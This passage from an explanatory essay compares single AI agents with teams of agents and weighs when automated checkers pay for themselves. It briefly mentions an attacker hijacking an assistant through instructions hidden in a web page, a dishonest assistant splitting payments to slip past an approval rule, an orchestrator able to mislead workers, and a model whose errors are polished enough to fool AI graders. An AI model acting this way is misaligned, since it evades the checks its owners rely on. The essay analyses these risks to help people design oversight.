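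The other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, run an experiment or spend longer on a hard problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool when acting would not help, so with enough experience to learn when that is, it should do at least as well as the tool.

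Even if both arguments are right, they don't favour a single assistant over a team, because the members of a team can all be agents. The last step also works in reverse, since a team can behave like a single agent by giving one member the whole job. The team should then do at least as well, provided the orchestrator does this when it should. Orchestrators often don't, as the VeriMAP experiment showed with school maths.

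The point about speed does apply to checkers, including automated ones. Suppose a worker takes nine minutes and its checker takes one. If the worker becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 minutes, and the check accounts for more than half of that. An owner in a competitive business will then be tempted to remove the check. Drexler's partial reply, for AI research, is that people can set goals and monitor progress without approving every step. That works less well for making a payment or deleting a file, which has to be checked beforehand.

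The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler more directly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post on the blog Thinking Complete. Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most intellectual jobs well before any single system could do everything, but he did not expect services to remain competitive with unified agents. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete.

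Ngo gives the post itself as an example of work that is hard to divide. Writing it required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations and wide background knowledge and kept changing during the writing. It is unclear how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the post. Ngo accepts that a capable system may have parts, but objects to requiring people to specify or even understand them, because training a whole system together often gives better results. If many services need the same skills, it is also more efficient to build one system that has them all.

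Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo argues that an overseer able to do this for any task would need broad knowledge, excellent planning and the ability to follow a project for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler might answer that the overseer can consist of bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether such a divided overseer could compete with a unified one, which neither text can settle.

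Developments since 2019 have partly supported both sides. General models now do many jobs that Drexler expected specialised systems to do, as Ngo's point about shared skills would suggest. But developers often give these models narrow roles, separate contexts and limited permissions, which makes the systems look more like Drexler's services. Commercial pressure to build agents has also been strong. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that laboratories make their models more agentic because users want it, and that training models to be effective also makes them more agentic.

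### Which is easier to oversee?

With a single assistant, an overseer has one record to read and one set of permissions to control. If the expense report is wrong, it is clear which agent got it wrong. In a team, the report can be wrong even though every agent did its part correctly, as happened when the two workers each entered the shared taxi. In both cases a person or company has to take responsibility, since an agent can't pay damages. But it is easier to assign a person to one assistant than to decide who is responsible for a misunderstanding between two agents.

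A single record can still be hard to read, because one assistant that handles all of a company's work could produce even longer transcripts than those METR had to review. In a divided system, reviewers can look at the handoffs between agents, but a single agent may make the same decisions internally.

A single assistant is also a single point of failure. If it misunderstands the user, the error can affect everything it does. If an attacker gains control of it, perhaps through instructions hidden in a web page, the attacker gets all of its permissions. Suppose one assistant controls €100,000 and has a 1% chance per year of being compromised. Splitting the money equally among ten agents, each with an independent 1% chance, leaves the expected loss at €1,000 a year. The chance of losing something rises to 9.6%, but the chance of losing everything almost disappears. An owner who could survive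 a €10,000 loss but not a €100,000 one should prefer the ten agents. The benefit shrinks if all ten run on the same model and read the same malicious page.

Dividing work among agents can create new failures even when every check works. Suppose an office requires a second approval for payments above €10,000. Three agents working on different projects each order €4,000 of equipment from the same supplier. The office has spent €12,000 without a second approval, and every payment was within the rules. A single assistant would have all three orders in its context, although a dishonest one could split a payment on purpose. A check on the total would catch both problems, but only if someone thought to add it. Drexler warned of a more serious version, in which services that are safe separately begin to act together like an agent with aims nobody intended.

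If ten agents can all talk to each other, there are 45 connections to watch, compared with ten if they communicate only through an orchestrator. This is a good reason to prefer Cognition's managers to unrestricted communication. But the orchestrator sees every result, writes every instruction and can mislead every worker, so the system again has a single point of failure. Its owner needs to check the orchestrator's plan and the assembled result as well as the workers' parts, and to enforce spending limits in software that the orchestrator cannot change.

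## When does dividing the work beat a single agent?

In June 2025, the same month Yan advised developers not to build multi-agent systems, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*. It describes a lead agent that plans a search, gives parts of it to helper agents that work in parallel, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. If this gain is relative, the score could have risen from 40% to 76%, for example.

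One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its helpers and found the answer. The single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

The team also used far more computation, which alone might explain why it won. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team had nearly four times the tokens of a single agent.

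### How much of the gain was extra computation?

Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. That figure and the 90.2% gain come from different tests, so we can't conclude that extra tokens produced 80% of the gain. A strong association between tokens and success also doesn't show how a single agent would perform with more tokens.

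A single agent may also be unable to use a larger token budget well. Its context fills up as it reads more pages, and Anthropic's system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Each helper has its own context and returns only its main findings, so the team can read more than would fit in one context.

Dividing the work can also waste tokens. When the lead agent in Anthropic's system gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started 50 helpers for simple questions. Anthropic fixed these problems by having the lead agent give each helper a goal, an output format and clear limits, and by adding rules about how many helpers to use for a question.

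A team can be faster than a single agent even when it is no more accurate. Running helpers and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. To find out whether a team also reasons better, we need to compare it with a single agent that has the same budget.

### The case for one agent at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison. They start with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M a summary of C that one agent passes to another. Then

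I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the second item reveals about the first. This is the data processing inequality. It means that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from.

An agent with the full context could write the summary itself and then answer from the summary alone, so it can do at least as well as an agent that has only the summary. In the receipts example, a note that reads "hotel, €118" may be enough to fill in a row, but only the receipt can settle a later question about whether breakfast was included.

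The argument assumes that the summary comes only from C, but a helper's message can contain something new if the helper opens a web page that the single agent never read. The argument also assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't.

Tran and Kiela tested systems on questions that require several linked facts. They gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. A single agent could use the full allowance itself, while the agents in each of five kinds of team had to share it. In a sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, workers complete them in turn, and another agent combines the results. In a debate, two agents answer and criticise each other. In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table gives the average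 percentage of correct answers for four models on two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning. At limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average, though most teams had nearly caught up by 10,000. Debate sometimes beat the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate got 47.0% of the harder questions right, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5%.

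The limits were maximums, so the systems didn't always use the same amount. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sequential team wrote about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent and still did worse. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, but often drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

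The exception appeared when Tran and Kiela damaged the context by masking some of its tokens or replacing them with random ones. The single agent did better with 30% of the tokens damaged, but the sequential team did better with 70%. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept a small lead. So a team may help when a single agent struggles to separate good information from bad, and a longer context alone may not cause that difficulty. All the questions were text puzzles that agents answered without tools, so the results are weak evidence about research like Anthropic's.

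### Long contexts and lossy handoffs

Damaging a context at random is an artificial test. In ordinary work, the context grows with every step, and models often make more mistakes as it gets longer. Anchan and Sen, whose formula for effective recall appeared earlier, modeled the tradeoff between these added mistakes and the information lost in handoffs.

They illustrate it with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. A step succeeds with probability e^(−g), where g grows with the number of tokens c in the context:

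g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c

At transaction t, a single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so g = 0.007 + 0.002t. Its error rate is 0.9% at the first transaction, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. To get the chance that a whole ledger of L transactions is right, we add up the values of g:

P(single agent succeeds) = e^−(0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1))

For ten transactions, the sum is 0.18 and the chance of success is 84%. For 100 transactions, the sum is 10.8 and the chance of success is 0.002%. The second term grows with the square of the ledger's length because a longer ledger has more steps and its later steps are less reliable.

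Now suppose each agent handles five transactions and then writes a 300-token summary for the next. The first agent's values of g add up to 0.065. Each later agent also has the summary in its context, which raises its sum to 0.0725. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the total, because there is about a 2% chance that lost information ruins the result. For ten transactions, the total is 0.065 + 0.0725 + 0.02 = 0.1575, which gives an 85% chance of success. For 100 transactions, which take 20 agents, the total is 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225, which gives a 16% chance.

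| Transactions | Single agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Work can be divided too finely. With one transaction per agent, the 99 handoffs lower the chance of success on 100 transactions from 16% to 5%. With 20 transactions per agent, the chance is also 5%, because each agent's context grows too long. If h is the risk of failure added by a handoff and a is the amount by which g rises with each step, the best number of steps per agent in a long task is about √(2h/a). Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5.

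If longer contexts don't cause more errors, a single agent always does better than a team. With an error rate of 1% at every step, it would complete 100 transactions correctly 37% of the time. A team with 19 handoffs would do so 25% of the time, because the handoffs would add errors and the shorter contexts wouldn't prevent any. This case matches Tran and Kiela's assumption that the single agent uses its context perfectly.

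At the other extreme, a handoff can lose almost no information. MAKER's agents lost none between moves because they passed on the position of every disk. If each handoff had carried a 2% risk of error, a run of a million would almost certainly have failed.

In the model, checks reduce a fresh agent's error rate but use tokens from the same budget. A check at each handoff is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than the worker could have prevented with the same tokens.

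### A test with real ledgers

The numbers in the illustration are invented, but Anchan and Sen also ran a similar task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals, fees and temporary holds. Some entries released a hold or reversed a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by number, so an agent had to remember the amount.

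The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. Anchan and Sen measured the cost of handoffs separately, by having agents continue the same ledgers from either the full history or a short note. From these two measurements, they predicted that teams with five transactions per agent would do better on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers of each length:

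| Transactions | Single agent, final balance right | Team, final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The team won at all three lengths. On a related measure that leaves out the fee calculations, the predicted success rates were within nine percentage points of the observed ones. The team also read much less input. On the longest ledgers, it processed about 200,000 tokens, while the single agent processed about two million because it reread its growing context at every step. Dividing the work therefore doesn't always use more tokens.

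This result comes from one small model on one kind of task, and the model had little room to reason at each step. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after finishing all the runs, which makes the close match less impressive. They didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so nobody has confirmed that the single agent wins below ten.

The task also made handoffs unusually easy. Each note listed the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, which is everything the next agent could need. The measured loss from a handoff was so small that the true loss could have been zero. When agents are looking for a software bug, they can't know in advance which earlier observations will matter, so a note of the same length would probably lose more.

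In an earlier trial with the same model, a long context made the model more likely to ignore an instruction but no worse at arithmetic. The researchers put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 5%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The model had received the instruction to include that line much earlier, so repeating it next to the problem might fix this without a second agent.

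### Which tasks gain from a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of single agents and teams across different kinds of task. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with a single agent and four kinds of team, in 260 combinations. All systems had the same prompts, tools and limits on computation.

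In the first kind of team, independent workers each attempted the task, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. In the third, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the single agent and the first two kinds of team completed.

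| Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Performance on financial analysis improved by 81% with an orchestrator. Separate workers could study news and regulation, a company's filings, and its operations at the same time. Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Averaged over all teams and tasks, the change was −0.3%, so having more agents gave no general advantage.

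On the planning task, which involved crafting items in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left the third to do the only necessary work. Their messages also used part of the shared budget.

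The budgets may have been less equal than intended. A team with an orchestrator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The team's overall success rate was almost the same as the single agent's (46.3% and 46.6%), but it had only about a third as many successes per token. If those figures are right, the team used about three times as many tokens, and the extra computation may explain some of the gain in financial analysis.

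### How errors spread with and without a central check

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work errors caused as they spread through a team. Based on an analysis of tokens in the records of the runs, they estimated that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are not relative failure rates; teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once the researchers took the teams' other features into account, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

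Other evidence suggests that the central check helped. Independent workers left out information that their next step needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for workers with an orchestrator. Teams with an orchestrator completed 46.3% of tasks, compared with 37.0% for independent workers, but that was only about as many as a single agent completed. The orchestrator also assigned the work, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the teams came from the check.

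Kim and colleagues tried to predict which system would do best. Their full statistical model has 20 parameters and explains 37% of the variation in success on combinations not used to fit it. A version with four parameters, based on the AI model's general ability and the number of tools and agents, explains 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little.

The full model picked the best system for 87% of the unseen combinations, but those involved models and benchmarks it had already seen. For three newer models on web research, it predicted that the mixed design would do best and succeed on 56% of tasks. The mixed design actually succeeded on 39% to 44%, and another kind of team did better in each case.

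Their firmest finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with a dividing line at a success rate of about 45%. The results for software repair and planning fit this. But a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will do better. Single agents completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, and teams hardly improved on that. The command-line and software benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

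### An expert's division and automatic ones

How the work is divided can matter more than whether it is divided. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design teams of agents automatically with a vote among five answers from one model. On science questions, web research and software repair, the automatic teams mostly did no better than the vote, and some cost ten times as much. They did help on very hard mathematics. With GPT-5, the best team solved 38% of the problems, compared with 34% for the vote, but it cost $1,288 instead of $116.

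The researchers then wrote a task that suits a team. Each problem contains tables of share prices and lists of trades by several investors. The question is which investor could have reached a certain profit first, or last. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another, so separate agents can do them at the same time.

They also designed a team for it by hand. One agent reads the question and lists the investors and their targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations and sees nothing else. An ordinary program passes the information along and compares the results. The table shows how this team did with GPT-5, compared with the vote and three of the automatic systems:

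| System | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers and a vote | 57.0% | $478 |
| DyLAN (automatic) | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra (automatic) | 63.0% | $910 |
| MAS-Zero (automatic) | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| Team designed by experts | 96.5% | $555 |

The experts' design nearly solved the task and cost 16% more than the vote. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it raised the score from 26.1% to 36.1% and cost less than the vote. With the older GPT-4o, it barely raised the score (22.1% to 22.6%), because the model kept making mistakes in the individual searches and calculations.

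The automatic systems often divided the work very little. In one, half of the 14 final designs ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, running on GPT-5, agents that were supposed to discuss their answers agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Giving those agents expert roles, such as "molecular chemist", worked no better than calling them all assistants. MAS-Zero used a verifier to choose among nine candidate answers, but with GPT-4o it picked the first one on the list more than 45% of the time, leaving the other eight unused.

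The researchers designed both the task and the winning team, so 96.5% shows what is possible when someone knows exactly how to divide a problem. Some of the gain came from the program, which coordinated the agents and compared dates without error. The baseline was a vote among five written answers, and an agent that could write and run its own program might have done much better.

Anchan and Sen attribute the gain to each agent's fresh context. That is plausible, but Jwalapuram and colleagues give the material's length as more than 50,000 tokens in one place and an average of about 4,300 in another. If the lower figure is right, length alone is unlikely to have hurt GPT-5's performance, and the benefit probably came from giving each agent a simple, well-defined job.

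### When each side's result holds

A single agent does better than a team with the same budget when the material fits in a context that the model uses well. It also does better when each step depends on details from earlier steps, as in crafting an item in Minecraft. In 2025, Anthropic also said most coding was poorly suited to teams because few parts of it can run in parallel.

Dividing the work does better than using a single agent when a single context would grow long enough to cause errors, and when the parts either depend little on each other or can be linked by a short note containing everything the next agent needs. The model also has to be good at the individual parts, and somebody has to know where to divide the task. The 200-receipt task meets these conditions.

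A team with a larger budget can also win because it makes more attempts or reads more sources. This may well be worth the money, as it was for the list of board members. But it is a reason to use more computation, not to divide the work, and a vote among several answers may use the same money better.

In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that writes itself a note, clears its context and carries on gets the same benefit as a team and incurs the same handoff penalty, so the number of agents is not the deciding factor. A developer can therefore test, without building a team, whether dividing the work would help. The developer would first check whether a single agent's error rate rises as its context grows, then run the same steps from the full history and from a note and compare the results. Anchan and Sen's whole ledger experiment, including the teams, took 27 minutes and cost about ten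 dollars.

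## Will checking become unnecessary as models improve?

Anchan and Sen's results describe one small model, and a better one might not need the same help. A finance office might build a checker for a model that misreads one receipt in twenty, and the next model might misread only one in a thousand. Some engineers therefore expect most of the structure around a model, including many of its checks, to be temporary.

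### The bitter lesson

Their argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay about 70 years of AI research. Sutton describes a pattern that has recurred in several fields. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps in the short term. Then progress stalls, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. A breakthrough eventually comes from putting far more computation into search and learning instead.

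In chess, many researchers worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton explains that researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, even though its price keeps falling.

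*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a blog post for engineers, applies this lesson to harnesses. It predicts that almost all of today's harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that elaborate arrangements of orchestrators, judges and critics will age badly. It also quotes the researcher Hyung Won Chung, who was discussing the design of models rather than agents. He advises people to add the structure that suits their current computing power and remove it later, because it will become the bottleneck.

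The post's best example comes from Lance Martin, who built a program for writing research reports in 2024. Models could not yet use tools reliably, so the program used one model call to split each request into sections. Parallel workers researched and wrote the sections, and a last step joined them. When models got better at using tools, Martin rebuilt the program as a team of agents but still had them write in parallel. The sections did not fit together, the problem Yan had warned about. Martin then moved all the writing into one final step, and the reports improved.

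The bitter lesson applies less clearly to checks than to the division of labour that Martin removed. A chess program that searches has to evaluate the positions it reaches to choose between moves. Learning by trial and reward also needs a way to decide what earns a reward, and the same post lists a verifier as one of the five parts of a training environment. So the lesson counts against building in a designer's ideas about how to do the work, such as a rule that a coding agent must build one feature at a time. It may even favour general checks that improve with more computation, such as producing ten solutions and testing them all.

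### A planner, a worker and a checker

Anthropic's March 2026 account, the source of the 27 criteria for the video game program, describes how one harness changed as models improved. An engineer wanted Claude to build complete applications without human help, and used three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A worker built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint, a checker clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it on functionality, visual design, code quality and how fully it delivered the product. If any grade fell below a threshold, the worker had to fix the problems.

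The engineer gave this harness and a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request to build a program for making video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its games did not work: characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. With the harness's program, the engineer could play a game, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

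This comparison doesn't show how much the checker contributed. The planner had turned the one sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted, and the harness also used much more computation. At first, the checker dismissed real problems it had found, tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, found verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in parts of the program that it had not explored thoroughly.

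The harness was slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and didn't show which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. An earlier harness had also regularly restarted the agent with an empty context, because Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when its context appeared nearly full. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the newer harness already left out the restarts and let the agent work in one continuous session.

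Opus 4.6 came out during this work. It could work for longer on complex tasks, so the engineer dropped the sprints and had the checker review the application only after the worker finished building it. The engineer kept the planner because without one the worker started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

With Opus 4.6, the checker was "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model could do reliably on its own, but it still helped on harder ones. For example, the engineer asked for a browser-based music production program, and the run took about four hours and cost $124. The worker ran for over two hours without sprints and tested its own work before handing it over. The checker still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the program had no controls for its instruments. In the next round, it reported that the record button switched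 on and off but captured no sound.

This is one engineer's account of a few runs. The engineer designed the harness, judged the results and reports no repeated trials. The engineer also doesn't report what the worker would have done if the harness had only told it to continue. This comparison matters because a false rejection alone improved the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Part of a checker's benefit can also come from its criteria. In a related experiment with website designs, the engineer gave the worker and the checker the same four criteria. Even before the checker gave feedback, the worker's first drafts were better than designs made without instructions. A single agent could use such criteria too. The checker then gave 5 to 15 rounds of feedback, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from a middle round to the final one.

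The engineer concludes that the range of useful harnesses moves but "doesn't shrink as models improve." When a model no longer needs help with one kind of task, developers can attempt harder ones.

### Old teams with newer models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested the idea on a larger scale by comparing single agents and teams on 15 datasets, using nine existing team designs. For three designs, they took the results from the original papers, which had used ChatGPT, and repeated the experiments with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the team's lead in percentage points.

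| Task | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Lead | Gemini alone | Gemini team | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 67.0 | 87.7 | 20.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 3.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 52.2 | 68.2 | 16.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77 | 85 | 8 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 0.8 |

The teams' lead has to shrink when the single agent already scores close to 100%, but that doesn't fully explain these results. The teams removed between a third and almost two-thirds of the single agent's errors with ChatGPT, but 31%, 6% and 13% with Gemini. On school maths, the team also wrote about 13 times as many tokens as the single agent, for a lead of less than one point.

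Gao and colleagues also compared the systems problem by problem. On about 80% of the problems, both systems succeeded or both failed. The researchers suggest that a single agent can do the easy tasks alone, while on hard tasks the team's success depends on the agent with the most difficult part.

Some of the teams' failures came from the collaboration itself. In one programming task, the reviewing agent kept suggesting unusual inputs until the coder lost track of the main problem. In a maths debate, one agent had found the correct answer, 55, but a summary of the round left out its reasoning. In the next round, the agent changed its answer to 28.

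The main exception was AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where teams consistently beat the single agent. This fits the engineer's experience at Anthropic, where extra structure helped most when the model could not do the task reliably.

The shrinking lead in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The older results come from papers that introduced the teams, whose designers had reason to choose settings that made the teams look good. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the number of problems that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved hardly changed, so the team's lead would have stayed about the same. Most of these teams also combined checking with other roles, so the results don't show how much a separate checker alone would help as models improve. Zhang and colleagues found that separate checkers still helped coding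 models in 2026.

### When a check pays for itself

The earlier rule for whether a check is worth its price left out false alarms. With them included, a check pays for itself when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

As before, p is the worker's error rate, r the checker's recall, L the loss from an error that gets through and c the cost of the check. The new terms are f, the share of correct items that the checker rejects, and F, the loss from each false alarm, such as the time someone spends finding out that nothing is wrong.

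Suppose a check costs $1, catches 60% of errors, and wrongly rejects 2% of correct items. Each of these false alarms costs $20. The table shows how the results per item change as the worker improves and as the stakes rise.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented | Check and false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $3.00 | $1.38 | $1.62 |
| 0.5% | $100 | $0.30 | $1.40 | −$1.10 |
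| 0.5% | $1,000 | $3.00 | $1.40 | $1.60 |

A check that is worth its cost today may cost more than it saves once the agent being checked makes a tenth as many errors. It would be worth running again if each remaining error cost ten times as much.

False alarms don't become rarer as the worker improves, because there is slightly more correct work to reject. When the worker's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the share of this checker's rejections that are wrong rises from 39% to 87%. Obeying every rejection could then do more harm than good, even if the check were free.

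The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a similar rule for inspecting parts. If inspecting a part costs k₁ and letting a defective one into production costs k₂, the factory should inspect every part when the share of defective parts is above k₁/k₂, and none when it is below. With a $1 inspection and a $100 loss, the threshold is 1%. The rule assumes inspectors catch every defect and raise no false alarms. With the less accurate checker in the table, the threshold is 2.3%.

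Deming's rule also requires the share of defective parts to be stable. A model's error rate can change when its developer updates it or when users bring new kinds of work, so an owner who stops checking every item still needs to check a sample to notice if the rate goes up.

Deming also urged factories to stop depending on mass inspection and to improve the production process so that fewer defects occur. This is much like the argument that developers should work on better models instead of more checkers. But a factory that makes the same part for years can keep its process stable, while the work people give AI agents keeps changing.

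Checks could also become cheaper. If models cost a tenth as much to run, the $1 check would cost 10 cents. Without false alarms, it would pay for itself even if the worker got only 0.5% of $100 items wrong. With the false alarms in the table, which cost 40 cents per item, it would not. So as models become cheaper and more accurate, reducing false alarms may become more important than reducing the cost of running a checker.

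### Do errors fall faster than tasks grow?

If the task stays the same, a better model will usually need less checking. The finance office will have the same kinds of receipts next year, so it may eventually be able to stop checking most rows. But people also use better models to do more. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step will fail about as often as before if its owner gives it tasks ten times as long. If the longer tasks also involve ten times as much money, each failure costs more.

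An owner has good reason to give models longer tasks as they improve, because handing over a longer task saves more human work. Competition may also push companies to use models for tasks that the models can only just manage. Errors in those tasks would then stay common however good the models became, even as errors in older tasks disappeared.

It is hard to say how error rates and task lengths are changing relative to each other in ordinary work, but a recent test suggests that many tasks are still too hard for models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks don't represent work in general, and a model can fall short of an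 employee and still be useful. But the result shows that a model can lead on capability tests without being reliable enough to work unchecked.

A model can also improve much more at some skills than at others. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, the model might need little help with a difficult calculation and a lot of help deciding what to calculate.

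Mowshowitz adds that Astra seems very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, which would be a problem for any owner who uses an AI checker. Suppose a worker's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but its remaining errors are so well presented that the checker catches only 30% of them, down from 60%. After the check, 2.1% of the work would be wrong, compared with 2% before, even though the worker makes fewer errors. Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's test, but a model can write persuasive answers without cheating.

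### Do checkers improve too?

A new model can also be a better checker, so checking might stay useful even as errors become rarer and harder to find. This seems likely when the checker can run a program or compare a spreadsheet row with a receipt. It is less certain when the checker has to judge whether an idea is good.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model is given both proposals and has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

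The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. Nearly all the other models scored so close to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks.

The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so this may be bad luck. Opus 5 was one of the newest models tested and still scored near chance, so newer models are not reliably better at this kind of judgement.

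Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the low scores. First, swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of the probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Second, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models scored 17 points higher on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. A checker's designer can correct for both problems, for example by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

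Only one model, Fable 5, improved consistently with more reasoning, scoring 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough basis for their judgments, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web.

The experts may also be wrong. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only for strongly confident judgements. It reached 77% when the test was limited to pairs with a large difference in scores. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results, so TASTE measures whether a checker agrees with experts, not whether it picks the better research.

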